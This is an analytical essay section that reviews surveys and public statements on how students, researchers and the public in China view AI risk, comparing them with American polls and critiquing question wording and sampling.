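Fears of losing control also came up in a survey about a proposed pause in training advanced AI. On 29 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. Within a week, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence and a centre for AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, both Chinese research groups, had collected 566 responses to a questionnaire about the letter. They published the results as the Center's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"*.

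The anonymous online questionnaire drew respondents from most of China's provinces, but the researchers do not explain how they recruited them. The respondents were clearly much more familiar with AI than the general public was. Four months after ChatGPT's release, about 92% already knew about very large AI models, and 85% had used products based on them. They included people who built large models, other AI researchers, and specialists in psychology, medicine and the humanities. Weighting could not make the sample representative of national opinion, because nobody knows how its members came to take part.

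The main question asked what respondents thought of the pause. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Support pausing systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.39% | 155 |
| Support pausing all large-model research for six months | 5.65% | 32 |
| Do not support a pause | 30.57% | 173 |
| Do not believe a pause would be effective | 29.51% | 167 |
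| Not accounted for in the published results | 6.88% | 39 |

In total, 33.04% supported one of the two pauses and 30.57% opposed a pause, a difference of only 14 people. The options also combined whether a pause would be desirable with whether it would work, so someone who would welcome a pause but expected laboratories to ignore it had to choose between supporting it and calling it ineffective. Support in principle could therefore have been anywhere from 33%, if nobody who chose "ineffective" would have welcomed a pause that worked, to about 63%, if all of them would have.

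People who worked on large models were the most opposed to a pause, at 45.71%. More than 27% of them still supported one of the two versions, though they had the most to lose. These figures are rough, since the percentages fit a group of 70 people, of whom 32 were opposed. One passage instead gives 45.71% as the share of *opponents* who worked on large models, but this is probably a slip because it does not match the total of 173 opponents. Specialists in psychology, medicine and the humanities were more supportive of a pause than those in AI and computer science.

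When explaining their answers in their own words, some supporters of a pause mentioned systems that people could not control, threats to human existence, the future enslavement of humanity and the destruction of the world. Others wrote about misuse, unemployment, secrecy, or a lack of rules that could keep up with the technology. Opponents argued that large models did more good than harm, that development and regulation could go together, or that nobody could really stop the research. One called the letter "just a show". A few thought the fears were meaningless because the models were much less capable than people imagined.

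These comments show that some people in China, at least in circles close to the technology, worried about extinction and loss of control in 2023. They do not show how common these worries were, because the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence did not publish how many people raised each one. It gave a share only for the view that large models are a dangerous tool of competition between nations, and that share, 0.15%, would be less than one of the 566 participants.

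### Near-unanimous support for rules

The respondents agreed much more about regulation. An "ethics, safety, and governance framework" should be mandatory for every large AI model used in social services, according to 90.81% of them. Support was 81.43% among people who worked on large models, 93.22% among other AI researchers and 100% among specialists in psychology and cognitive science. Even among the 173 people who opposed a pause, 82.66% were in favour.

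Most respondents who wanted rules were also optimistic about large models. Of the whole sample, 86.04% thought that continued work on these models would have a positive effect on society, so at least 77% must have both held that view and supported mandatory rules. By the same reasoning, at least 19% of the sample, or more than half of those who supported a pause, must have supported it while expecting large models to be good for society.

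This is evidence against the claim that people in China oppose limits on AI, which is one part of the risk-dismissive picture. The respondents chose to take part and were interested in the letter, so they may have cared more about safety than other people did. But many of them did work that the rules would restrict, and four in five of those working on large models supported the rules. Strong opposition among the general public would therefore be surprising.

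### Does support for regulation show fear of catastrophe?

The Center's researchers read the 90.81% support as a sign of serious concern because the proposed rule was demanding, covering *every* large model used in social services. But a rule can apply universally without being a response to disaster. Packaged foods carry ingredient lists, for example, though hardly anyone considers these foods a catastrophic risk.

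The question concerned models already used in services for the public, where the likely harms are bad advice, leaks of personal data, unfair treatment and fraud. A rule on those services would not prevent a system from escaping control during training or testing, which could in principle happen before any service used it. The phrase "ethics, safety and governance" is also broad enough that people could support it with completely different dangers in mind. It is even more ambiguous in Chinese, because *anquan* covers both safety and security.

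An answer reveals a fear only if people who have the fear are more likely to give that answer than people who do not. Suppose that 20% of a population fears an AI catastrophe. If 95% of the fearful and 90% of everyone else support mandatory rules, the share of fearful people among the supporters is

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 21%.

Learning that someone supports rules would then raise the estimated chance that they fear a catastrophe by only one percentage point. The pause question could be more informative, because supporting a pause means giving something up. If 60% of people who fear a catastrophe and 26% of everyone else supported a pause, total support would be about 33%, as in the survey, and 37% of supporters would fear a catastrophe. These shares are invented, but they show why almost universal support for a measure can reveal so little about people's reasons for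 supporting it.

The survey allows a rough check on whether fear of AI drove support for rules. If it did, people who opposed a pause should have been much less likely to support rules than other respondents. Of the 173 opponents, 143 (82.7%) supported rules, compared with 371 of the other 393 respondents (94.4%). This gap of about 12 points shows that attitudes to the pause and to rules are somewhat connected. But support was so high in both groups that most of it must come from something they shared.

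Approval of state oversight could be that shared factor. Some people may support regulation because they think it is already working. In the study by Gillespie and colleagues, 69% of Chinese respondents were satisfied with existing safeguards and 67% were concerned about bad outcomes, so more than a third must have been both. A question about regulation cannot measure these people's concern separately from their approval of the authorities. Xinhua treats stronger legal safeguards as a reason for Chinese optimism, in which case support for regulation would go along with confidence in AI.

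China's main rules for chatbots and similar services took effect only in August 2023, so people surveyed that April could not have been endorsing them. Many may still have expected the state to regulate a new technology as a matter of course. They may also have agreed because they were not asked to accept slower growth, higher prices or weaker products in return for safety. Few people reject "ethics" and "safety" when they have to give up nothing for them. Researchers would learn more by specifying a tradeoff, or by asking whether the government should forbid companies to build a system that nobody could reliably shut down.

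More recent policy shows that support for limits on AI in China can also come from fear for jobs. Farquharson reports that on 23 October 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments to "exercise prudence over the scope, intensity and pace" of AI use in labour-intensive industries. Farquharson thinks no body this authoritative had called so clearly for slower adoption before, although the government still wants AI to spread widely. A worker who fears replacement would have good reason to support that limit, even without ever having thought about extinction. It would do little for someone who fears a loss of control, since slowing the use of AI in factories does not stop a laboratory from training a more powerful model.

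## What did students at Peking and Tsinghua universities say about AI risk?

Support for regulation is weak evidence of whether people fear an AI catastrophe. Corvino and Li asked students at Peking and Tsinghua universities about catastrophe directly on 18–20 April 2024. They collected 1,028 valid responses, about half from each university.

The researchers recruited participants through each university's "Treehole" (树洞), an online platform open only to its current students. They paid each participant a random amount between 3 and 20 yuan ($0.42 to $2.80) through WeChat, a messaging and payment app. Participants had to give a WeChat ID, so no one could answer twice from the same account. The researchers also rejected responses from outside the two universities.

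| Statement or proposal | Agreed | Neutral or unsure | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 17.5% | 32.6% |
| Development of large-scale AI should pause worldwide for at least six months | 35.2% | 21% | 43.3% |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 25.7% | 13.6% | 60.7% |
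| AI could threaten the human race | 17.3% | 19.0% | 63.7% |

The summary at the top of the published article misstates two of these figures. It lists support for regulation as 31% and the share who thought safe AI needs cooperation as 7%. The correct figures are 85.31% and 60.7%, and the summary includes only the digits after the decimal points.

About 60% of the participants were men. Neither university publishes its gender balance, but Corvino and Li estimated from indirect sources that the student body was also about 60% men, so they did not weight the results. An error in that estimate would barely change the result for the question about good and harm, where 82.9% of men and 75.8% of women were optimistic. If half of the students were women, the overall figure would be 79.4% instead of 80%.

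Who chose to answer, and how carefully, could matter more. Students who like technology are more likely to open a survey about AI. The checks that Corvino and Li describe would stop bots and repeat entries, but not people who clicked through without reading. Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues ran a similar survey at Harvard that month, with a trick question about alien abduction, and had to discard 53 of 326 responses (*Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, 2024). If one in six of the Chinese students had picked answers at random from a five-point scale, about 13% of the rest would have agreed that AI could threaten the human race, and about 88% would have expected more good than harm.

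### Why AI came last in one ranking and near the top in another

Corvino and Li also asked the students to rank possible causes of human extinction and risks from AI, and the two rankings seem to conflict. Among the causes of extinction, misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want) came last on both first-place votes and overall score, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. But when the students ranked the risks of AI by how much these concerned them, existential risk came second on first-place votes and third on overall score. Surveillance or loss of privacy ranked first on both measures, with 26.6% of first-place votes.

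The extinction ranking compared misaligned AI with other ways humanity could end, whereas the ranking of concerns compared existential risk with other harms from AI, such as misinformation, inequality and bias. Suppose a student puts the chance of extinction at 5% from nuclear war, 3% from a pandemic, 2% each from climate change and a natural disaster, and 1% from misaligned AI. That student will rank AI last as a cause of extinction, but may still find a 1% chance of extinction more concerning than bias in AI systems.

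Corvino and Li asked how *likely* each cause of extinction was, but how *concerning* each risk from AI was. Concern also depends on how bad the outcome would be. In an April 2023 YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans about nine possible causes of extinction, AI similarly ranked fifth by concern but seventh by likelihood. Corvino and Li's questions also used different terms, and "existential risk" includes deliberate misuse of AI, which "misaligned AI" leaves out.

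Existential risk received the second-most first-place votes among what appear to have been seven options, so its share must have been between about 12% and 27%. That fits with the 17.3% who agreed that AI could threaten the human race. Existential risk ranked lower on overall score, which suggests that some students put it first but many others put it well down the list.

### Where the contrast with Americans is weak

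Corvino and Li concluded that the students were more positive about AI than people in the United States and Europe, and less worried about an existential threat. They based most of their questions on American polls. The closest model was Elsey and Moss's (2023) *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, an online survey of 2,444 adults conducted for the research organisation Rethink Priorities on 14 April 2023. Corvino and Li also drew on YouGov's polls and on a Monmouth University (2023) telephone poll of a random sample of 805 adults. The wording and answer options in these polls often differ from those in the student survey, and several of the apparent contrasts depend on these differences.

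Like the students, Americans considered AI the least likely cause of extinction among those listed. Elsey and Moss asked Americans to pick the single most likely cause, and 42% chose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI, the lowest share for any of the five named causes. The students ranked their whole list instead, so the scores are not comparable.

AI has since risen in American polls, though less than its rank suggests. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 16% of Americans put it among their top three causes, placing it fifth of eleven. The same four causes had ranked above it in 2023, so AI would still have come last on that year's shorter list. Americans under 30 were an exception, with 21% choosing AI, about as many as chose a pandemic (20%) and more than chose an asteroid (13%).

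**Worry in daily life.** The students may have worried more than Americans about AI in their daily lives. In Elsey and Moss's survey, 72% of Americans worried only a little or not at all, compared with 49% of the students. But the Americans had no neutral option, which 20% of the students chose. If all of those students had answered "a little" instead, that share would have been 69%, almost the same as in the United States. At the other end of the scale, 31% of the students and 28% of the Americans were worried. Corvino and Li say they used the exact wording of the American question, but their English version asked only about effects on the respondent's own life, whereas Elsey and Moss asked about *negative* effects on people's lives and on society.

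Half of the students thought that AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, compared with 67% of Americans. The American figure includes everyone who thought this at least "moderately likely", whereas students with similar doubts might have answered "neutral". Adding the neutral students raises the Chinese figure to 67.5%. Counting only Americans who thought it "highly likely" or more lowers the American figure to just over 40%, which makes the students seem more likely than Americans to hold this view.

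Corvino and Li report that Tsinghua students were more familiar with AI than Peking University students but less likely to expect it to surpass humans. At Harvard, by contrast, students who had taken a class on AI were more likely to expect this within 30 years. Either familiarity with AI affects opinion differently in different places, or some other difference between the two Beijing universities matters more.

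Support for AI regulation was high among the students, while American support ranged from 55% to 82% depending on the question. A Harris poll for the research organisation MITRE found 82% support when it asked about government regulation in general, as Corvino and Li did. Elsey and Moss found 70% support for a federal agency like the one that approves drugs. Monmouth University found 55% support for a similar proposal, but 76% among adults under 35. That was only nine points below the students, even though the proposal was more demanding.

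The Chinese students' combination of views is more distinctive. At least 65% both expected AI to do more good than harm and wanted the government to regulate it, whereas Elsey and Moss found that Americans who expected more good than harm were more likely to oppose regulation.

### Where the contrast is stronger

The students were far more optimistic than Americans that AI will do more good than harm. Elsey and Moss found that 48% of Americans expected more good, 31% more harm and 19% an even balance. Among people who took a side, 61% of Americans and 91% of the students expected more good. The students were responding to a favourable statement, which can raise agreement, while the Americans chose between good and harm. Wording can have a very large effect. When Monmouth University described AI as computers able to "think for themselves", only 9% of its respondents expected more good than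 harm. The 80% of students who agreed with the statement is close to the 78% that Ipsos found among the Chinese public in 2022, so there is no sign that the students were less enthusiastic than other Chinese respondents.

The difference between American and student views on a pause is also hard to explain away. Elsey and Moss found that 51% of Americans supported a pause and 25% opposed it, while 35% of the students supported one and 43% opposed it. The neutral shares were almost equal, at 20% and 21%, so the answer options cannot account for the gap. YouGov tested three wordings on randomly chosen groups and found support of between 57% and 61%, even when it included critics' arguments. However, all three wordings referred to a pause on "some kinds of AI development". Corvino and Li asked about stopping large-scale systems worldwide, which is a bigger step, and they asked a year later, when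 the open letter was no longer news.

The sample's make-up could explain part of the difference. In the American survey, men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause, and the oldest adults were the most supportive, so young and mostly male students should be less supportive. But supporters outnumbered opponents in every American group that Elsey and Moss examined. Support among the students was close to the 33% in the Chinese pause-letter survey of 2023.

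Views on AI's threat to humanity are the most important comparison for the claim that China dismisses AI risk, and the hardest to make. Corvino and Li compared their 17.3% with answers to a YouGov question about how *likely* AI was to cause extinction, but they had asked the students how *worried* they were that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the human race". Their wording is almost identical to Monmouth University's. Americans' answers have varied widely with the wording, including in a 2026 poll of 3,008 voters for the magazine The Argument, which Jain (2026) describes in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

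| Survey | View of the threat | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University, January 2023 | Very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence | 55% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | Extinction by AI is at least somewhat likely | 44% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Extinction by AI is likely | 27% |
| Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | Extinction by AI within 50 years is at least moderately likely | 22% |
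| Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | Extinction by AI within 10 years is at least moderately likely | 9% |
| Corvino and Li, April 2024 | Agreed that AI could threaten the human race | 17.3% |

The 9% and 22% are closest to the students' figure, but they are poor comparisons because the students' question had no time limit. Monmouth University's 55% is the best match in wording, but it comes from a scale with no neutral option. If the 19% of students who chose the neutral option had all chosen "somewhat worried" instead, 36% of students would have been worried. That is still well below 55%, and ten points below the 46% of Americans aged 18 to 34 who were worried.

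A ten-point gap would be too small to rely on, because Monmouth University's margin of error was 5.7 points for the full sample, which implies roughly 11 for that age group. Its finding that younger Americans were less worried than older ones also conflicts with YouGov's poll, in which 60% of those under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among people aged 65 and over. The students were probably less worried than young Americans, but we can't tell from these polls by how much. The year between the surveys seems to matter less, at least on the American side, since overall concern was 46% in YouGov's April poll and 43% when YouGov (2023) asked again that November.

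It is also unclear what the students meant. As Elsey and Moss point out, people who say how concerned they are about extinction may be reporting how likely they think it is, how terrible it would be, or how anxious they feel. Corvino and Li asked about worry but reported the answers as agreement or disagreement that AI could pose a threat. A student who thought extinction possible but did not worry about it could reasonably have disagreed.

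### Elite students and the general public

All these comparisons are between students at two elite universities and American adults of all ages and education levels. Harvard undergraduates are a closer match. Hirabayashi and colleagues surveyed them on 18–24 April 2024, almost the same dates as the Chinese survey, and analysed 273 responses.

About 40% of the Harvard students agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares this with a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement. The polls differed in timing and setting, but a 30-point gap within one country suggests that elite students' views can differ greatly from the general public's. If Harvard students were also 30 points below the public on Monmouth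 University's question, only 25% of them would be worried, not far above the 17% in Beijing. Nobody asked them that question, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

Nor did Corvino and Li ask whether extinction should be a global priority, so the 17.3% is not comparable with Harvard's 40%.

When Harvard students described their biggest concerns about AI in their own words, only 9 of 134 answers were about extinction, compared with 44 about job loss. Students in Beijing might have mentioned existential risk just as rarely if Corvino and Li had not put it on their list.

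### Caveats and readers' objections

Corvino and Li warn that fear of the security services may lead people in China to give acceptable answers instead of honest ones. They promised anonymity but had to collect WeChat IDs to pay participants. They considered most of their questions apolitical. The exceptions were the questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States, and the students' answers to those matched the government's preferences.

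When the survey appeared online, a reader wondered how much the payment and the request for a WeChat ID had influenced the results. One author replied that the students they met had seemed relaxed and mostly amused, since personal surveys are so rare in China. But students who disliked giving their IDs could have ignored the invitation, and the authors would never have met them. The authors had not sought official approval and said that nobody had given them any trouble.

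Another reader asked how many people in China would say that the government should regulate *anything*. The authors didn't know and had never seen a Chinese survey that asked. This is a serious gap, because if 85% would also want the government to regulate bicycles, the result wouldn't show an attitude specific to AI.

A third objection was that the English wording on cooperation is ambiguous. According to the authors, the Chinese question asked whether the safe development of AI *requires* cooperation between the two countries, so the 60.7% who "disagreed" in the English report must have agreed in the Chinese original. Some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster says, and this habit, known as acquiescence, would have raised support for cooperation in the Chinese version but lowered it if the students had answered the English one. There is no close American comparison for this question.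 The polls that Corvino and Li cite concern a ban on AI in drone warfare and the sale of advanced chips to China.

A reader also challenged the conclusion that the students were less concerned than people in the West. The authors replied that they were relying on other surveys of Chinese opinion as well as their own, and conceded that there was far less data from China.

### Student surveys since 2024

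The students answered before OpenAI released GPT-4o and before the American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI, both in May 2024. No repeat of the survey seems to have appeared since. Tsinghua had earlier prepared a questionnaire on a similar subject for its *Risks and Governance of AI from the Perspective of Chinese Youth* (2020), but that was almost three years before ChatGPT.

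Later researchers have surveyed Chinese students about AI mainly as it affects their studies and careers. *Perceptions of AI in Higher Education* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied how students at a leading Chinese university viewed AI in education. *Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat* defines the threat as harm to a person's own opportunities, skills, career or status. *Artificial intelligence in higher education and graduate employability* lists that survey, of 548 students, alongside two others, of 458 and 564 participants, that also concern careers.

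American opinion has also changed. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern among young adults has kept rising, so a new survey in Beijing would need a new American one for comparison.

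## What do Chinese AI researchers think about catastrophic risk?

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, by Yi Zeng and Kang Sun, reports one of the few surveys to ask AI researchers in China about a threat to human existence. The survey collected answers from 1,032 people between 18 May and 14 July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and founded the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, where Sun is a research fellow. The Center later helped to run the pause-letter survey of 2023.

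"Strong AI" in their survey covers both artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do everything people can do, and superintelligence, which would surpass people in every respect. The researchers published the 13 questions online and shared them through groups of friends and WeChat Moments, the app's social feed. Participants answered anonymously and could skip any question. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and three national associations for AI, computing and automation also invited experts, and 63 people with honours from these four bodies took part.

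Only 298 of the participants worked in AI, 146 of them as scholars and 152 in technical research and development. Another 282 worked in other natural sciences, 55 in the humanities and social sciences, and 397 in other professions. The overall percentages therefore mostly reflect the views of people outside AI.

### Most saw a threat and wanted strong AI anyway

| View | All participants | Experts with honours |
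|---|---|---|
| Strong AI should be developed | 77.1% | 79.0% |
| Strong AI poses an existential risk to humans | 68.4% | 72.1% |
| Strong AI can coexist harmoniously with humans | About 69% | 69.4% |

More than 76% of people working in AI thought strong AI was possible, as did 80.7% of the experts with honours. The experts' percentages are consistent with 61 or 62 answers per question, which implies that 44 of 61 saw an existential risk.

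If everyone answered both questions, at least 46% of the sample thought both that strong AI posed an existential risk and that people should develop it. That is almost six in ten of those who favoured development. A Chinese researcher's support for building strong AI is therefore weak evidence that they see no danger in it.

People working in AI were less likely than others to see an existential risk, but the overall result suggests that the gap was probably not large. If fewer than half of the 298 people working in AI had seen one, at least 76% of the other respondents would have had to see one, a gap of at least 26 points. Zeng and Sun describe the share outside AI only as "relatively higher". Among the experts with honours, whose awards came from AI, computing and automation bodies, 72% saw an existential risk, which also suggests that the belief was common in the field.

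When asked an open question about the risks of strong AI, participants most often wrote about systems that people could not control. Some mentioned the destruction of humanity, and others mentioned machines ruling or enslaving people. Unemployment and a wider gap between rich and poor were also common answers. The experts' reasons for seeing a threat included the lack of trustworthy safeguards, machines becoming self-aware, and competition with humans for resources. These answers show concern about loss of control more directly than any poll of the Chinese public does.

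A yes-or-no question can't show how serious people thought the risk was, though. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could truthfully say strong AI poses an existential risk, and so could someone who put it at 90%. The question also presupposed strong AI, so a person who thought such systems were centuries away could answer yes without worrying about anything laboratories were building.

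This may partly explain why 68% saw a threat here, compared with 17% of the students in Corvino and Li's survey, which asked about AI in general. A third of those students did not expect AI ever to surpass humans. Recruitment probably mattered too, because Zeng and Sun's survey spread partly through the social networks of people who study AI ethics, and their friends and colleagues may worry about AI more than most people do.

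### When participants expected strong AI

The most common answer for when strong AI would arrive was 2050, followed by "after 2120". Including "after 2120", 89.1% of all participants and 87.9% of those working in AI chose a date. The rest, about 11% and 12%, presumably thought it would never arrive. But up to 24% of those working in AI had not agreed that strong AI was possible, so some of them may have chosen "after 2120" to mean never.

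Zeng and Sun compare the 89% with an earlier survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in which the figure for AI experts was a date of about 2109, and suggest that Chinese scholars expect strong AI later than foreign scholars do. But the two figures measure different things. Walsh asked experts for the year by which human-level AI would have a given chance of existing. The 89% is the share of people who chose any date at all, so it would be just as high if they had all chosen "after 2120".

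The experts with honours expected little progress by 2030. Thirteen of the 62 thought autonomous AI would reach the level of a fruit fly at most, and only three thought it would reach the level of a human. Their views may have changed since. Among researchers worldwide, the expected date of human-level AI became 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

### Chinese researchers in international surveys

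Larger surveys of AI researchers have included people from China without being designed to study them. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first wave, a 2016 survey of 352 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) returned to the same two conferences and had 738 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) extended the survey to six conferences and journals and received 2,778 responses in October 2023.

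In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London emailed almost 100,000 people who had recently published AI papers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) analyses 4,260 responses.

| Survey | How it identifies Chinese researchers | How many there were | Answers on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Country of undergraduate university | Fewer than about 124 | All countries combined |
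| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Region of undergraduate university | Counted within Asia | By region |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Country of work | About 300 | All countries combined |

The 2016 limit of 124 comes from a check on who responded, in which 30.5% of 406 people had studied in Asia. The figure of 300 is 8% of the 3,765 people who told O'Donovan and colleagues where they worked.

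Baobao Zhang and others surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in late 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The respondents' combined forecast gave human-level AI a 50% chance of existing by 2060, and they were largely optimistic about its effect on society. This worldwide average would hardly change if the Chinese respondents were much more or less worried than the others, so it doesn't show how worried they were.

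Studies of AI risk specialists are an even poorer source of evidence about Chinese opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts. Of the 211 who gave their region, only 17 were in Asia.

### Earlier forecasts from researchers trained in Asia

The largest regional difference in the AI Impacts surveys concerns timing. The 2016 survey asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers who had been undergraduates in China gave this a 50% chance of happening within 28 years, compared with 76 years for those who had been undergraduates in the United States. The figures for Asia and North America were 30 and 74 years. The regional difference remained after Grace and colleagues adjusted for gender, citations, seniority and the form of the question.

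The Chinese figure comes from a small group. Only 259 people answered this question in 2016. If the same share of them had studied in Asia as in the whole sample, about 79 had studied in Asia, and fewer had studied in China.

The gap was also much smaller for specific jobs. Researchers trained in Asia expected machines to be able to replace surgeons about ten years sooner than those trained in North America did, but the two groups' estimates for truck drivers differed by less than six months. The groups may have disagreed more about what "every task" included than about how fast AI would progress.

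*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025), the journal version of the 2023 study, reports that in all three survey waves, researchers trained in Asia expected human-level AI significantly sooner than those trained in North America. In 2023, researchers trained in Asia expected it 11 years sooner than everyone else combined. The earlier 44-year gap was between Asia and North America alone, so the two figures don't show that the gap shrank.

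These results cast further doubt on Zeng and Sun's suggestion that Chinese scholars expect strong AI unusually late. The most common answer in their survey was 2050, which was then 29 years away. That is close to the 28-year median among Chinese-trained researchers in 2016 and far from the 76-year median among American-trained researchers. The comparison is rough because the most common answer is not the median.

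### How likely they thought extinction was

Researchers in the 2023 survey also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI on humanity, assuming that it would exist. The medians below need not add up to 100%.

| Long-run effect on humanity | Trained in Asia | Trained in North America |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
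| On balance bad | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% |

Researchers trained in Asia were more optimistic overall, but the typical researcher in each group gave the worst outcome a 5% chance. If this pattern also holds among researchers in China, a poll that asked only whether AI would do more good than harm would make them look less concerned about catastrophe than Americans, when the real difference was in how much good they expected.

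Other questions in the survey asked directly about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 10% for people trained in Asia and 5% for those trained in North America or Europe. The groups' levels of worry could differ by much less than this twofold gap, because many people answer such questions with round numbers like 5% or 10%. If 51 out of 100 people answer 10% or more, the median will be about 10%, but if 49 do, it may fall to 5%. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of all respondents answered at least 10%, so a difference of a few percentage points in how many people chose 10% could have doubled the median.

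The question's wording had a similar effect. When Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 researchers how likely it was that "future AI advances" would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, the median answer was 5%. They asked a separate group of 661 how likely it was that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause it, and the median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Naming a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

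Researchers trained in Asia appear to have taken catastrophic risk at least as seriously as those trained elsewhere. This is only indirect evidence against the claim that Chinese AI researchers dismiss catastrophic risk, because being trained in Asia is not the same as working in China.

The Asian group includes people who studied in India, South Korea, Japan and elsewhere, and many of its members have since left the region. In the sample of AI researchers that *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes, 265 came from Asia but only 98 lived there, so at least 63% of those from Asia had moved away. If half of the Asian group in the AI Impacts survey studied in China and 63% of these now work abroad, then fewer than one in five members of the group work in China. Their answers could differ greatly from the group's median without changing it much.

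Researchers in Asia also took part in the 2023 survey at a lower rate, 84% of the average. The survey covered researchers who had published at leading international venues, so it missed engineers at Chinese companies who don't publish and academics who publish only in Chinese.

AI Impacts has since run another wave. Replying to AlexChalk's (2025) question, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in July 2025 that results for 2024 "should be out soon". The journal article published that October still covered only 2022 and 2023.

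### What researchers worry about most

The London survey is more useful for identifying people who work in China, because O'Donovan and colleagues asked for each respondent's country of work. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for the probability of extinction. Of the 3,718 answers, 3.4% concerned existential risk, fewer than concerned malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) or lost jobs (7.1%).

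Some answers about loss of control fell into other categories, such as "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk brings the total to about 10% at most, since an answer could count in more than one category.

The 3.4% is consistent with the 5% median from AI Impacts, because researchers would name extinction only if they ranked it above every other problem. Few might do so even if all of them took the risk seriously.

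O'Donovan and colleagues nevertheless object to the AI Impacts surveys. They argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as experts on the future, hides how uncertain they are and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also note that the group behind the surveys focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the finding does not depend on one leading question. Respondents answered two of four differently worded questions about outcomes like extinction, and the median answer was 5% for three of the questions and 10% for the other. It adds that alarmed or bored respondents did not distort the results by dropping out, since 95% of those who started reached the final page.

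The similar medians make it unlikely that most researchers considered extinction impossible. But people who would never have raised the subject themselves may still write "5%" when asked for a number in a survey, so the medians don't show that researchers think about extinction unprompted.

Neither result comes with a breakdown for China, and a breakdown of the London survey would be very imprecise. If the 300 Chinese respondents answered like everyone else, only about ten of them named existential risk. Chance alone could then put the Chinese share anywhere between about 1% and 5%. The survey was also only in English, so it would have missed researchers in China who read English papers but would rather not explain their worries in English.

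### Four scientists who warn about AI

Because there is so little survey data, people often rely on public statements to learn what Chinese researchers think. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* covers Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, whose warnings differ more than a list of quotations would suggest.

**Huang Tiejun**, the chairman of BAAI, wrote as early as 2015 about machines that surpass the human brain. He was hopeful then, though he admitted that humanity might meet "angels or devils". In a 2021 paper, he and six co-authors traced the dangers of AGI to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and machine "consciousness" that people cannot control. They proposed better ways of understanding AI systems, methods for aligning and controlling them, and common standards for how developers build and train them.

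Huang signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but in a 2025 interview he favoured speeding up work on defences. When asked whether safety conflicts with progress, he said people should build stronger shields instead of blunting the spear. He has also called for investing as much in dealing with risks as in development, though he doubts this will happen. His own academy has produced little safety research.

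**Zhou Bowen** directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is state-backed like BAAI. He began discussing catastrophic risk publicly much later than Huang. He has spoken about the risks of superintelligence, but his main complaint is that safety work lags behind capabilities work. In a speech he proposed an "AI-45° Law", which calls for the two to advance at the same rate, as a 45-degree line on a graph would show. He also wants developers to build safety in from the start instead of adding it to finished models. His laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities, but SafeWork-R1, one of its flagship "safe by design" models, uses much the same training methods as other advanced models.

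**Zhang Bo**, who helped found the field of AI in China in the 1970s, uses "loss of control" in an unusually broad sense. He told the 2022 Wuzhen internet conference that people had expected to lose control of machines only once the machines rivalled human intelligence, but that "we have already lost control" of much simpler ones. He was talking about neural networks that behave unpredictably, and he stressed the dangers of deepfakes and fraud. At the conference, he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons.

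Zhang has separately warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops a consciousness of its own. He proposes legal limits on deliberate misuse, thorough testing and supervision to prevent accidents, and international cooperation. He also believes that control involves a trade-off, because a machine needs some freedom to become intelligent. A count of Chinese scientists who fear "loss of control" could therefore include or exclude him, depending on which of his remarks it used.

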